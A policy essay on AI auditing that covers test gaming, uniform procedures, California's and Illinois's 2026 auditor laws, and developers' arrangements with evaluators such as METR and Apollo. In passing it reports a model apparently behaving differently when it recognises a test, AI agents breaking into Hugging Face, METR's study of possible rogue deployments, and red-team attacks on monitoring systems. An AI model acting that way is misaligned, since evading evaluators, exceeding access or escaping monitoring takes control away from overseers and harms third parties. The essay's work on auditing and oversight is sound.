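If companies know the tests in advance, they can train their models to pass them. This undermines the argument for uniform procedures, which are meant to make results comparable. In the earlier formula, the effect of the method cancels out only if it is the same for both companies. Suppose two models are equally good, and each would score 70 on questions it had never seen. One company trains its model on the known test and scores 95, while the other doesn't and scores 70. Both auditors used the same method,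 but the 25-point difference comes entirely from training on the test.

METR observed that Sol reasoned about the test environment and had considerable awareness of its situation. A model that recognises a standard test might behave differently during it, even if its developer did not intend it to.

### Shared blind spots

If every auditor follows the same procedure, they all miss the faults it doesn't detect. Suppose a procedure overlooks 20% of serious faults. If a company's next auditor uses an unrelated procedure that also overlooks 20%, only 4% of the faults will escape both. If the next auditor repeats the old procedure, the full 20% may escape again. Uniform procedures therefore reduce the benefit of rotating auditors.

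In accounting, the in-house audit manuals that make accounts more comparable also seem to spread mistakes. Baugh and Schmardebeck (2023), in *Auditor Style and Common Disclosure Issues*, studied the SEC's comments on company filings. Companies with the same Big 4 auditor tended to have the same disclosure problems, and their problems became more alike the longer they kept the auditor. There was also some evidence that companies that changed auditors took on the problems typical of the new auditor's clients.

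The DSA audits also had gaps. Article 38 requires platforms to offer an option for recommendations that aren't based on profiling the user. Critics complained that Facebook's option didn't stay switched on, but according to Holznagel, EY didn't mention this as a problem. EY, KPMG and Deloitte, which together did 17 of the first 19 audits, also included similar statements in their reports that they gave no assurance on the design or operation of the platforms' algorithms.

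The firms were already following a common procedure when they declined to judge duties under investigation. EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO belong to an industry group, the European Contact Group, which had recommended this in many cases. Albert thinks the unstated reason was fear of liability if the Commission later disagreed with them. FTI ignored the recommendation and gave readers more information than the others. If the EU had made the most common practice compulsory, it would have made FTI's audit worse. This seems a strong reason not to let auditors write the uniform procedure alone.

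### Procedures that age

Fixed procedures also go out of date, which is Manheim and colleagues' main objection to them. Besides examples from ChatGPT, they cite image generators, which can now write legible text inside pictures. Auditors used to check only language models for biased language, but may now have to check image generators too.

A test can become less useful as models improve, even if nothing in it is wrong. METR's tasks, for example, still distinguish weaker models from one another but are too short to measure the strongest ones reliably. A test's designers can add harder tasks, but then scores on the new version don't mean the same as scores on the old one. To make them easier to compare, the designers can run both versions on the same models for a while. If several models score about ten points lower on the new version, readers can allow for that when they compare results from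 different years. This works only if developers keep the older models available.

Ema and colleagues point out that AI systems are regularly retrained after release. So even an audit that follows a current procedure may describe a version that nobody uses any more, and two companies' results may not be comparable if one audit is a month old and the other is eleven months old.

### A common core with other tests around it

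The usual reply to these objections is to standardise only part of the audit. Every auditor would run a common core of tests and report the results in the same format, and would add tests that are secret, that change each time, or that the auditor chooses. This is a good reply, but each type of added test solves a different problem and has its own difficulties.

The DSA shows that, besides a report template and a grading scale, the core has to define the terms that platforms defined for themselves and specify what an auditor must do when it can't reach a conclusion. For AI models, it would also have to set out which version to test, which prompts to use and how to treat cheating.

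Secret tests are the best way to counter training for the test. An overseer could give every auditor the same secret questions, so the results would remain comparable. It could also compare each model's score on those questions with its score on equally difficult public ones. In the earlier example, one company would score 95 on the public questions and 70 on the secret ones, while the other would score 70 on both. The first company's lower score on the secret questions would suggest that it had trained for the test.

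The questions would be hard to keep secret. METR tested Sol through OpenAI's own interface, as evaluators often do, and a developer can in principle record whatever passes through such an interface. The overseer would therefore have to retire questions after use or run the model where the developer couldn't see them.

The overseer could avoid much of this problem by drawing new questions at random from a large pool for each audit, but one company may then get easier questions than another. With 100 questions and scores of around 70%, two equally good models could easily differ by up to 13 points through luck alone. With 1,000 questions, that falls to about 4 points. The overseer also has to keep refilling the pool, which costs money every year.

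Tests that the auditor chooses are the best protection against shared blind spots, since different auditors will look in different places. The results of these tests can't be used to rank companies, so an auditor should report them separately, as faults it found, and explain what it tested and why. If one auditor finds an important fault this way, the overseer can add a test for it to the next version of the core. All auditors would then look for it, and the core would stay more up to date.

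The weakness of this arrangement is that auditors may have little reason to choose demanding tests. Suppose two auditors run the core equally well, but one spends another month looking for unusual faults. Its audit will cost more and find more, so a company that can choose its auditor may prefer the other one. The statistical test wouldn't catch the less thorough auditor, whose results on the core would look normal. An overseer could require a minimum amount of extra testing and inspect it, but the incentive would remain as long as the company chose the auditor.

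The value of comparable results also depends on what the reader needs to know. An employer choosing between ten hiring programs needs a ranking, so a large common core of tests would serve it well. A regulator checking whether a new model can help someone make a weapon needs to know what that model can do, regardless of how its competitors score. It then makes sense to keep the core small and put most of the effort into secret tests and tests that the auditor chooses.

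Somebody also needs the authority to settle disputes about the core. In reports published in late 2024, auditors first declined to judge compliance with duties that were under investigation. Holznagel called the practice illegitimate in June 2025. A second round of audits had the same gaps, and when Albert wrote in December, the Commission had still not formally said whether the practice was allowed.

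## California and Illinois: the first laws on AI auditors

On 9 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws that place some AI auditors under state oversight. AB 1405 requires them to register with the state and follow rules on independence. SB 813 lets auditors with proven expertise in AI risks apply to become independent verification organisations (IVOs), a higher status that is voluntary. The state's Government Operations Agency will run both schemes. California is the first American state to regulate who may conduct AI audits, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

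California regulates auditors, but neither of its new laws requires a company to hire one. New York City, by contrast, made employers buy audits without regulating the auditors.

### Which audits the law covers

CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces the enacted text, which applies to a "covered AI audit", meaning an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law on AI. The law covers only auditors who assess the AI system or model on behalf of a third party, so a company's own test team presumably doesn't count.

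SB 53, a California law from 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and implement it. An outside auditor's check of whether a developer is following its framework would therefore probably be a covered audit. METR's measurement of how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol can complete probably wouldn't be, because no state law limits the length of tasks a model can complete.

The definition focuses on procedures more than products. SB 813 uses the same definition, but an earlier draft of the bill covered audits of whether an AI system met the minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. The final text replaced this with internal controls, processes and systems. An auditor may still test the model to check whether the controls work, but the definition no longer mentions the model's safety. TÜV Rheinland's audits of the breast implant maker PIP had the same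 weakness.

### Registration

From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit in California without registering. An auditor must give the agency its contact details, the California laws it audits against, any certifications it holds and a short description of its services. It must also submit its standard operating procedure, naming the standards it applies and explaining why it thinks its methods are accurate. It may black out trade secrets in the procedure. The agency publishes all this and charges an annual fee to cover its costs.

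AB 1405 doesn't require auditors to hold any particular qualification, and it gives the agency no express power to refuse an application. An auditor with no certifications could apparently register by leaving the entry for them blank. The agency's website must state that registration isn't an endorsement, but auditors must also print their registration number on their advertisements, and clients may well mistake it for an endorsement.

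Registered auditors must assign staff who together have the skills to do the audit, and the audit must follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". The agency can also adopt further standards on independence and competence, and the effect of registration will depend largely on whether it does.

### Conflicts of interest

A registered auditor can't carry out a covered audit if it has a financial, business, employment or other tie that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit doesn't count as such a tie. The auditor also can't review anything it materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the client.

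This would stop a firm from building a developer's incident-reporting system and then auditing it, but it wouldn't clearly stop the firm from selling the same developer advice on an unrelated subject. The auditor could lose the income from that advice by reporting honestly. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act lists services that an auditor may not sell to its client, whereas California relies on a general test that auditors will first apply to themselves. A large enough contract for unrelated advice might fail that test, but the law sets no figure.

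The rule on jobs became weaker as the bill went through the legislature. Earlier drafts barred an auditor from taking a job with an auditee within 12 months of completing the audit. The enacted law bars individuals from seeking, negotiating or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor could apply to the developer as soon as the audit is finished.

A 12-month rule still applies to people who move from the auditee to the auditor. Someone who worked for the auditee in the past year can't join the audit if their job gave them material responsibility for what is being audited, or a material part in it. The draft was stricter here too, ruling out the audit if the auditee had employed the auditor in any role during that year.

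The rule the legislature dropped addressed the more serious problem. An auditor who hopes to work for the developer can be lenient and not mention a job until the audit is over. The legislature could have kept the year's wait for only the people who lead audits and sign the reports. Applying it to everyone might have made it harder for small audit firms to recruit, because their staff would have had to give up a likely next employer.

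### What the report contains and who sees it

A report on a covered audit must include:

- the scope and objectives of the audit;
- the results, with the documents needed to support them;
- measures that would reasonably fix each deficiency, where appropriate;
- whether the auditee has put its internal safety standards into practice, so far as the audit covers them;
- the limits of the audit, including anything within its scope that the auditor didn't assess and any material gaps in its evidence or access;
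- a signed and dated statement that the audit followed the law.

The item on limits may be the most useful. An auditor that agrees not to look at something within the scope has to disclose the gap or sign a false statement. But the law doesn't set the scope, so an auditee could ask the auditor to exclude an awkward subject from the start.

The list also makes clear that California expects auditors to give guidance as well as a verdict. New York's auditors were divided on this, and some thought an auditor should give only a verdict. If the client adopts the auditor's suggestion, the auditor may have to judge next year whether its own idea worked. The ban on self-review probably doesn't prevent this, since suggesting a control isn't the same as designing or running it.

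The auditor gives its report to the auditee, and AB 1405 doesn't require either of them to send it to the state or publish it. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that Newsom vetoed, was stronger. According to LegiPlex, it would have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and show the Attorney General the unredacted report on request.

Auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, but they don't have to send them to the agency. Without the reports, the agency can't compare how often different auditors find serious faults, which is the easiest way to spot a lenient one.

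### Complaints and removal

Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct through the agency's website. The agency may then investigate and obtain the information it reasonably needs. It keeps each complaint until ten years after the auditor's registration ends, and shares complaints with other state agencies when enforcement requires it.

New York City relied on complaints too, and researchers knew of none in the law's first months. California could have the same trouble. The auditee sees the report but has no reason to complain that it is too favorable, and outsiders may never see it, which leaves the auditor's own staff to report problems. Under AB 1405, an auditor can't stop its employees from reporting a suspected violation to the state or punish them for doing so. This protection may be the most important part of AB 1405's enforcement, since KPMG's scheme to cheat inspectors ended because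 one of its partners spoke up.

An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration, and the agency can refer it to the Attorney General. From 2029, losing registration would end an auditor's covered work in California, which could be a heavy penalty. The auditor in the worked example stood to lose $1.0M on average by reporting honestly. Suppose it does only covered audits and has ten other clients, each also worth $2.0M. Losing its registration would cost it all eleven clients, or $22M, so a 5% chance of that would be enough to make honesty the better choice. With only two other clients, it would lose $6M, and the chance would have to be about 17%.

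The agency must first give the auditor notice and a reasonable opportunity to correct the violation or contest the removal. This is fair to an auditor that made an honest mistake, but a dishonest one could write a lenient report and correct it only if caught. If half the auditors caught kept their registration by correcting their reports, the chance of detection needed to deter lenient reports would double, to about 9% for the larger firm and 33% for the smaller one.

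AB 1405 sets no fines. It also specifies no penalty for selling covered audits without registering, although the Attorney General might be able to act under other laws.

### Separate treatment for accountants

Licensed accountants must register, but AB 1405 treats them as meeting its requirements on report contents and independence if they comply with California's accountancy law, the code of conduct of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, and the institute's standards for this kind of work. Their reports must still address the subjects AB 1405 requires.

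If the agency finds that an accountant in good standing has broken the law, it must notify the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates and reports back. This makes some sense because the board can already take away an accountant's licence. But a board that specialises in accountancy may find it hard to recognise a bad audit of an AI system.

The exemption could also undermine later reforms. AB 1405 lists the agency's power to adopt further independence standards among the requirements that accountants are deemed to satisfy. On a plain reading, if the agency brought back the 12-month wait before an auditor could join an auditee, that rule would bind a specialist AI evaluator but not a large accounting firm. A company could then avoid the rule by hiring the accounting firm.

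### Independent verification organisations

Under SB 813, the agency decides who qualifies as an IVO. The enacted text, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), requires applicants to show their competence and describe the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system in operation, has enough technical experts, manages its conflicts of interest and stays free of control by the company it assesses. AB 1405 has no such test of competence, though the one in SB 813 applies only to auditors that volunteer for it.

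An IVO may charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. The company can still choose a more lenient auditor next time. Requiring market rates also offers little protection, since the going rate in Gujarat was too low to pay for proper measurements.

The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending an IVO's designation. It must consider conflicts of interest, poor records, cybersecurity lapses, false statements in audit reports and failure to follow appropriate standards.

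After its first year, each IVO must send an annual report to the agency and the legislature. The report must summarise the IVO's standards and methods and list any changes to its application, along with any changes to its governance or funding that affect its independence. The IVO doesn't have to report how many audits it did or what it found. It can redact trade secrets and security matters if it describes what kind of information it removed and why, and it must keep the full version for five years.

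SB 813 addresses comparability by requiring the agency, where practicable, to align its criteria with existing audit standards and to accept audits that companies have already bought to meet similar requirements. The agency must also set up working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. These companies have some reason to stop each other from writing an easy standard, but they all gain if the standard is easy for everyone.

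### What SB 813 lost

SB 813 was originally a bill on how long occupational therapists should keep their records. Under Senator Jerry McNerney's first AI version, the Attorney General would license private bodies for three years at a time. These bodies would certify AI models as safe and withdraw the certificate from any model that no longer met their requirements.

In return, developers would have received protection from lawsuits over injuries and property damage. Certification was at first an affirmative defence, so a developer could defeat a claim by showing that its model was certified at the time of the harm. A later draft reduced this to a rebuttable presumption, meaning a court would have assumed that the developer of a certified model took reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise.

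The next version dropped the presumption and proposed a California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission. According to the California Assembly, the commission would have published a minimum standard for AI auditors, covering compliance with California law, and an advanced standard for systems that went substantially beyond it. The commission would also have set procedures for suspending auditors. It was close to the permanent board that Manheim and colleagues want, with some of the disciplinary powers that Raji and colleagues would add.

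The final version of SB 813 replaced the commission with the Government Operations Agency and narrowed the job. The agency identifies and considers standards that others have written and uses them to set criteria for IVOs, but it doesn't have to write its own audit standard. If published standards conflict, as Manheim and colleagues complain, the agency can choose between them when it designates IVOs, but the bill doesn't oblige other auditors to follow the agency's choice.

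### Relevant to a lawsuit, but not conclusive

SB 813 has a milder clause in place of the presumption. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A developer can use the audit as evidence that it was careful, but the court can still find the developer liable. American courts often treat compliance with industry standards in much the same way, so the clause may not change much.

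The three versions differ greatly in how much a developer could gain from a lenient auditor. Suppose a developer faces a $100M claim and has a 40% chance of losing, so its expected loss is $40M. A certificate that defeats the claim is worth $40M. One that creates a presumption and halves the chance of losing is worth $20M. If an audit is only evidence and lowers the chance to 35%, it is worth $5M. Tirole's model implies that auditors are harder to keep honest when more is at stake, so the legislature was right to remove the stronger protections, at least while nobody inspects the auditors.

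However, the change removed the main reason for a developer to volunteer for an audit, which was protection from lawsuits. Under SB 813, no company has to engage an IVO or undergo a covered audit to develop or use AI in California. Mondaq reasonably advises that an audit can help reduce liability. But if the audit finds a fault that the developer then ignores, the report may become an injured person's best evidence, so a cautious lawyer might prefer not to have one.

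### The revised deadlines

Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom brought some of their deadlines forward in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026).

| Step | Deadline in the law | Deadline in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the criteria and application process for IVOs | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
| Set up the auditor registry, the fees and the complaints page | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
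| Start issuing registration numbers and publishing auditors' details | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
| Ban unregistered auditors from covered audits | 1 January 2029 | No change |

The order moves the deadline for the IVO criteria up by eight months and the deadline for the registry up by 13, though Mondaq describes the deadlines as moving up by about a year. The order does not change the date of the ban. Registration will therefore be voluntary for 13 months, and an auditor that the agency removes from the registry during that time could keep working. The order binds the agency only as long as the governor keeps it in force, and a new governor, Xavier Becerra, takes office before either deadline.

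### Illinois requires the audits

Illinois's SB 315, by contrast, requires large AI developers to have an audit every year from 2028, but it creates no registry of auditors and no board to oversee them.

A yearly audit requirement has advantages. A developer can't avoid a bad report by not commissioning one, or delay the audit until it has fixed its problems. Auditors can expect steady work, which should encourage more of them to enter a field that has too few. But, like New York City's law, the requirement doesn't make any public body responsible for checking how good the auditors are.

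California's rules will fill only part of the gap, because AB 1405 applies to audits of compliance with California law. If a developer uses the same safety controls to comply with both states' laws, a single audit could serve for both, and from 2029 the auditor would have to register in California. An auditor that checked only compliance with Illinois law would not have to register. Careful developers in Illinois might also choose a California IVO voluntarily, but the developers that most need a strict auditor are less likely to do so.

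### Objections from business

The California Chamber of Commerce objected that AI auditing has no settled standards. The audits in New York and the EU largely support this, since auditors there disagreed about what to measure even when the measurement was required by law. AB 1405 is a partial concession on this point, because it requires auditors to follow recognised standards only where appropriate ones exist.

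The Chamber's objection would be stronger against a law that requires companies to buy audits, as Illinois's does. California's register can collect auditors' procedures before anyone agrees on the best one, and making them public should make agreement easier. McNerney has also called on countries and AI companies to set up standards committees, as Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports. But the commission in his earlier draft would have met the Chamber's objection better, because its job was to write the missing standards.

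The Business Software Alliance, a trade group for software companies, complained that companies and auditors would face different rules in different places. It also thought the qualifications for auditors were thin. The worry about fragmentation is reasonable, since Illinois and California already differ. SB 813 aims to reduce the problem by following existing standards and accepting equivalent audits where possible. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, says that regulation in one jurisdiction helps prepare the way for rules in another. Newsom wants national rules and blames the federal government for their absence.

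The complaint about qualifications is right about AB 1405, which requires auditors to list their certifications but does not require them to have any. The agency could fix this by setting minimum qualifications, but this would make the fragmentation worse if other states did not set the same ones.

The sponsors mainly argue that the alternative is worse. "We cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework," Bauer-Kahan said when Newsom signed the bills, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Sen. Jerry McNerney argued in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* that California had to act because Washington was unable or unwilling to. Both arguments support having outside auditors but leave open whether these laws will make the auditors honest.

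### Objections that the laws are too weak

Evaluators told Bauer-Kahan that they have to be careful because they want developers to let them back in, and she wonders what they leave out of their reports. The main weakness of AB 1405 is that it doesn't remove this pressure, since the auditee can still choose the auditor, pay it and refuse to hire it again.

Evaluators that charge no fee have a similar problem. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and METR investigated. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR's inquiry used about $400,000 of credits for OpenAI's models, which OpenAI supplied free. METR ran the inquiry with a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. OpenAI could have limited the inquiry by supplying fewer credits, although METR had little financial interest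 to protect because the credits paid for analysis and weren't a profit. AB 1405 exempts reasonable pay for an audit from its conflict rule but doesn't mention in-kind help such as free credits.

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares AI audits to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. She proposes that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common pool, an idea the AI company Anthropic has also endorsed. She also wants evaluators to share their results so others can judge the quality of their work. California's laws don't require pooled funding or shared results.

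Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, makes a different criticism. He warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when they have an assessment only to satisfy the law, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan thinks that strong legal requirements can prevent testing for show. New York's experience suggests that both are partly right, because its law produced audits that companies wouldn't otherwise have published, but many clients wanted little more than an acceptable ratio.

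The laws' defenders can also argue that the laws are only a beginning, and MLex (2026) calls them the first step in building the infrastructure for future audit requirements. Building the infrastructure first makes some sense, given what happened when the EU set deadlines for medical devices before it had enough certifiers. But starting with a register doesn't explain why the legislature weakened the rule on jobs.

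### The missing tools

The table sets the two California laws against the overseer's tools described at the start.

| Tool | What California has enacted |
|---|---|
| Registration | Compulsory for covered audits from 2029, with no test of competence |
| Ban on other services | Auditors can't review their own work; a general test covers other conflicts |
| Cooling-off period | 12 months for some people coming from the auditee, none for people leaving to join it |
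| Rotation | None |
| Outside appointment | None |
| Inspection | Only investigations that follow a complaint |
| Back-check | None |
| Discipline | Removal from the registry, loss of IVO status, referral to the Attorney General |
| Disclosure | Auditors' details are public, but their reports needn't be |

California's system can strike off dishonest auditors, as Gujarat's old system could, but it doesn't include outside appointment of auditors or back-checks of their work, the two main changes tested in the Gujarat experiment.

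The agency could fix some of this without a new law. SB 813 leaves it to write the criteria for IVO status, so it could require IVOs to open their files to routine inspection. It could also ask them to record their tests in enough detail for someone else to repeat them. A full back-check would be harder, because the developer would have to keep the tested version of the model available, and neither law requires this. Outside appointment almost certainly needs legislation, because the agency can't assign auditors to companies that have no duty to be audited.

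### The November recommendations

Newsom's order also gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November 2026 to recommend stronger laws. The agency had to consider, among other things, whether developers should host IVOs in their offices and whether IVOs should verify the safety documents that developers must already file.

The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, has that date, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, and Newsom released it two days later. Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich advised on it as outside experts. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) gives the main proposals. The state would set minimum standards for AI companies, and independent organisations would have to test their models during training, development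 and deployment. The state could also order the shutdown of a dangerous model and limit the use of AI to design its own successors.

The largest change for auditors would be licensing. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that the state would license IVOs and revoke the licence of any that lacked independence or technical expertise. UA.News adds that IVOs would turn the state's standards into test procedures, have sufficient access to the models and give regulators their unredacted findings. Regulators could then compare auditors, which AB 1405 doesn't let them do.

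The report also suggests that the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors instead of letting AI companies hire them. This is the report's most important idea for keeping audits honest, and also its most tentative. A similar plan for American credit rating agencies was never put into effect, so a suggestion to consider one gives little assurance that the state will act.

Another proposal is to add a surcharge to the fees that AI companies pay auditors and spend the money on CalCompute, a public computing service. This seems a poor way to raise the money, because a company that chose a more thorough and expensive auditor would pay a larger surcharge. At a hypothetical rate of 10%, it would pay $100,000 on a $1M audit and $200,000 on a $2M one. A levy based on the company's size, like the one that funds the PCAOB, wouldn't rise with the price of the audit.

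The report covers only catastrophic risks, not harms such as automated discrimination. Its coauthors argue that a system of qualified auditors for catastrophic risk would make it easier to test for other harms later. The governor's list of main proposals doesn't include routine inspection of the auditors or back-checks of their results.

None of this binds anyone until the legislature acts. On 1 December, Newsom said that four lawmakers had drafted bills from the report and that he would issue another order the following week, so that agencies could prepare before the bills passed. McNerney has proposed safety standards and mandatory evaluations (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*). Newsom would like a special session, in which new laws could take effect immediately, but the decision is more likely to fall to Becerra. Becerra has called the report "a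 starting point that I will build on" and promised to put independent verification into law.

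## Voluntary rules for evaluators of the most capable models

California's laws don't require any developer to hire an outside evaluator, and Illinois's yearly audits don't begin until 2028. For now, the companies that build the most capable models mostly decide for themselves which evaluators to let in and on what terms. The EU's code of practice for such models calls for them to give evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means in practice.

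*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers typically grant access to confidential information through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. A developer can therefore strongly influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the evaluator publishes.

For its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the finished model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw written reasoning. OpenAI also answered a questionnaire about risk. METR signed a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish.

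Payment varies more than access does. According to the marketing company Stan Ventures, OpenAI gives its assessors either money or cheaper computing, and says payment never depends on whether the results are positive. California has the same rule for IVOs. METR's *Featured Research* says METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations, though Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and free use of them. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly.

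The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, also lets its members decide whether to use outside assessors. Its *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* gives three reasons to use them: they can confirm a developer's safety claims, apply independent methods and supply missing expertise. Members use them "where appropriate".

### The wish to be invited back

Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan has described evaluators who are careful because they want to be given access again. Her account is second-hand and names nobody, but METR has described much the same pressure in its own work.

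METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and answered questions about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which confidential facts it could publish. METR then wrote the public report, which concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but couldn't have made them highly robust.

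No company could veto the public report, which METR considers an improvement on earlier arrangements. But METR also acknowledges that its need for good working relationships affected the project:

- Any company could leave without METR telling the public, at any point before it approved the use of its confidential information.
- Companies could remove confidential details, and METR set a fairly high bar for objecting.
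- METR left out some unflattering claims that it thought were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.
- It tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies.

METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out a poorly supported claim is normal caution, but readers would need to know whether METR was equally strict with claims that flattered the companies. Letting companies withdraw without disclosure seems the most serious of the four concessions. The company with the most to hide has the most reason to withdraw, and readers couldn't tell from the report whether a fifth company had done so.

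There is also evidence that METR can be blunt. In May 2026 it reviewed part of an Anthropic report on the risks of AI systems that automate AI research, and wrote that the report did not "adequately" support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought revealed little about the overall risk because of its small sample and how it framed its questions. The criticism didn't end the relationship, since Anthropic gave METR much deeper access five months later.

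This is encouraging, but METR is the best-known evaluator in the field, and a company that dropped it after a critical report would attract attention. A smaller evaluator has less protection. Readers also can't tell from METR's published criticisms how many others it softened.

The pressure can be large even without a fee. Suppose donors give an evaluator $20M a year for studies that need access to unreleased models, and one developer supplies the models for a quarter of that work. If that developer withdraws access, the evaluator can't do $5M of the work its donors paid for. The auditor in the earlier worked example could lose only $0.4M a year from its client.

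CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that METR raised about $71M in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6M in contributions in all of 2024. This makes METR less likely to need a developer's money, but some of its planned work, such as risk assessments and investigations of AI incidents, often requires a developer's cooperation.

### Anthropic's resident evaluators

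On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company with employee-like access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same at his company.

Anthropic started in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Anthropic wants evaluators to see that information and publish their conclusions. It also says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess.

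Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customers' data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic has also encouraged its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

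METR is at the highest of three levels that Anthropic is developing.

| Level | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions | None named |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second level | METR |

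At the second and third levels, evaluators can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what Anthropic removed. This discourages Anthropic from removing embarrassing facts under the pretext of confidentiality, because readers would learn that the evaluator objected. But it works only if the evaluator is willing to object, and METR admits that it was reluctant to do so in its earlier project.

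The levels also give evaluators a new reason to please the company they evaluate. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review. SecureBio may well be entirely honest, but the company whose report it is reviewing will decide whether to move it to a higher level.

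Accenture has a more familiar conflict of interest. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group since they became partners in December 2025. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the evaluation. Like Andersen at Enron, Accenture could lose more than its evaluation fee if it upset its client, because it also has a share of the joint business with Anthropic.

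### OpenAI's narrower version

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, which the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes in detail.

A team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months inside OpenAI assessing whether training encouraged models to work secretly against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice if they did. METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns by trial and reward). Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of some of OpenAI's own safety tests. Goodfire will study what happens inside the models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make them safer, which sounds more like consulting than auditing.

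Apollo's contract has some good terms. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions, and it will list the questions it couldn't assess.

Its rule on interviews is more worrying. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an employee tells Apollo that managers ignored a safety alarm, but there is no written record and OpenAI declines to confirm the story, Apollo can't publish it. Apollo can say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, so readers would at least know that something was missing. The rule may prevent Apollo from printing unfounded gossip, but so would letting it report unconfirmed accounts as unconfirmed.

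Thezvi welcomes the agreements and the choice of evaluators, but argues that the agreements don't fulfil Altman's promise. The evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the four projects tests whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. METR had wanted a broader survey of misbehaviour, including an analysis of internal incidents. Transluce can't tell the public what it finds about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

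OpenAI describes these as first-phase pilots. It intends to give Transluce broader access for about eight weeks in early 2027 and has provisionally agreed to a second assessment by METR. OpenAI's arrangement may therefore improve, but Anthropic's is now much closer to what both companies promised.

A dispute over dismissals makes OpenAI's limits on conversations more important. In October OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak to outsiders. OpenAI disputes his account and says it remains committed to outside assessment. Whoever is right, employees who have heard about the dismissals may hesitate to tell an evaluator something awkward, and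 evaluators would then lose the kind of source that exposed KPMG's inspection scheme.

### Does living with the developer make evaluators better or worse?

Closer access helps evaluators find faults. METR's *Updates* describes two exercises, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which outsiders spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor the company's own AI agents. They found new vulnerabilities at both companies. An evaluator who could only send questions to a finished model would probably have missed them.

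Access can also prevent false alarms. If a model does something alarming in an evaluator's test, internal records may show that the test was faulty or that a safeguard would have stopped the model in real use.

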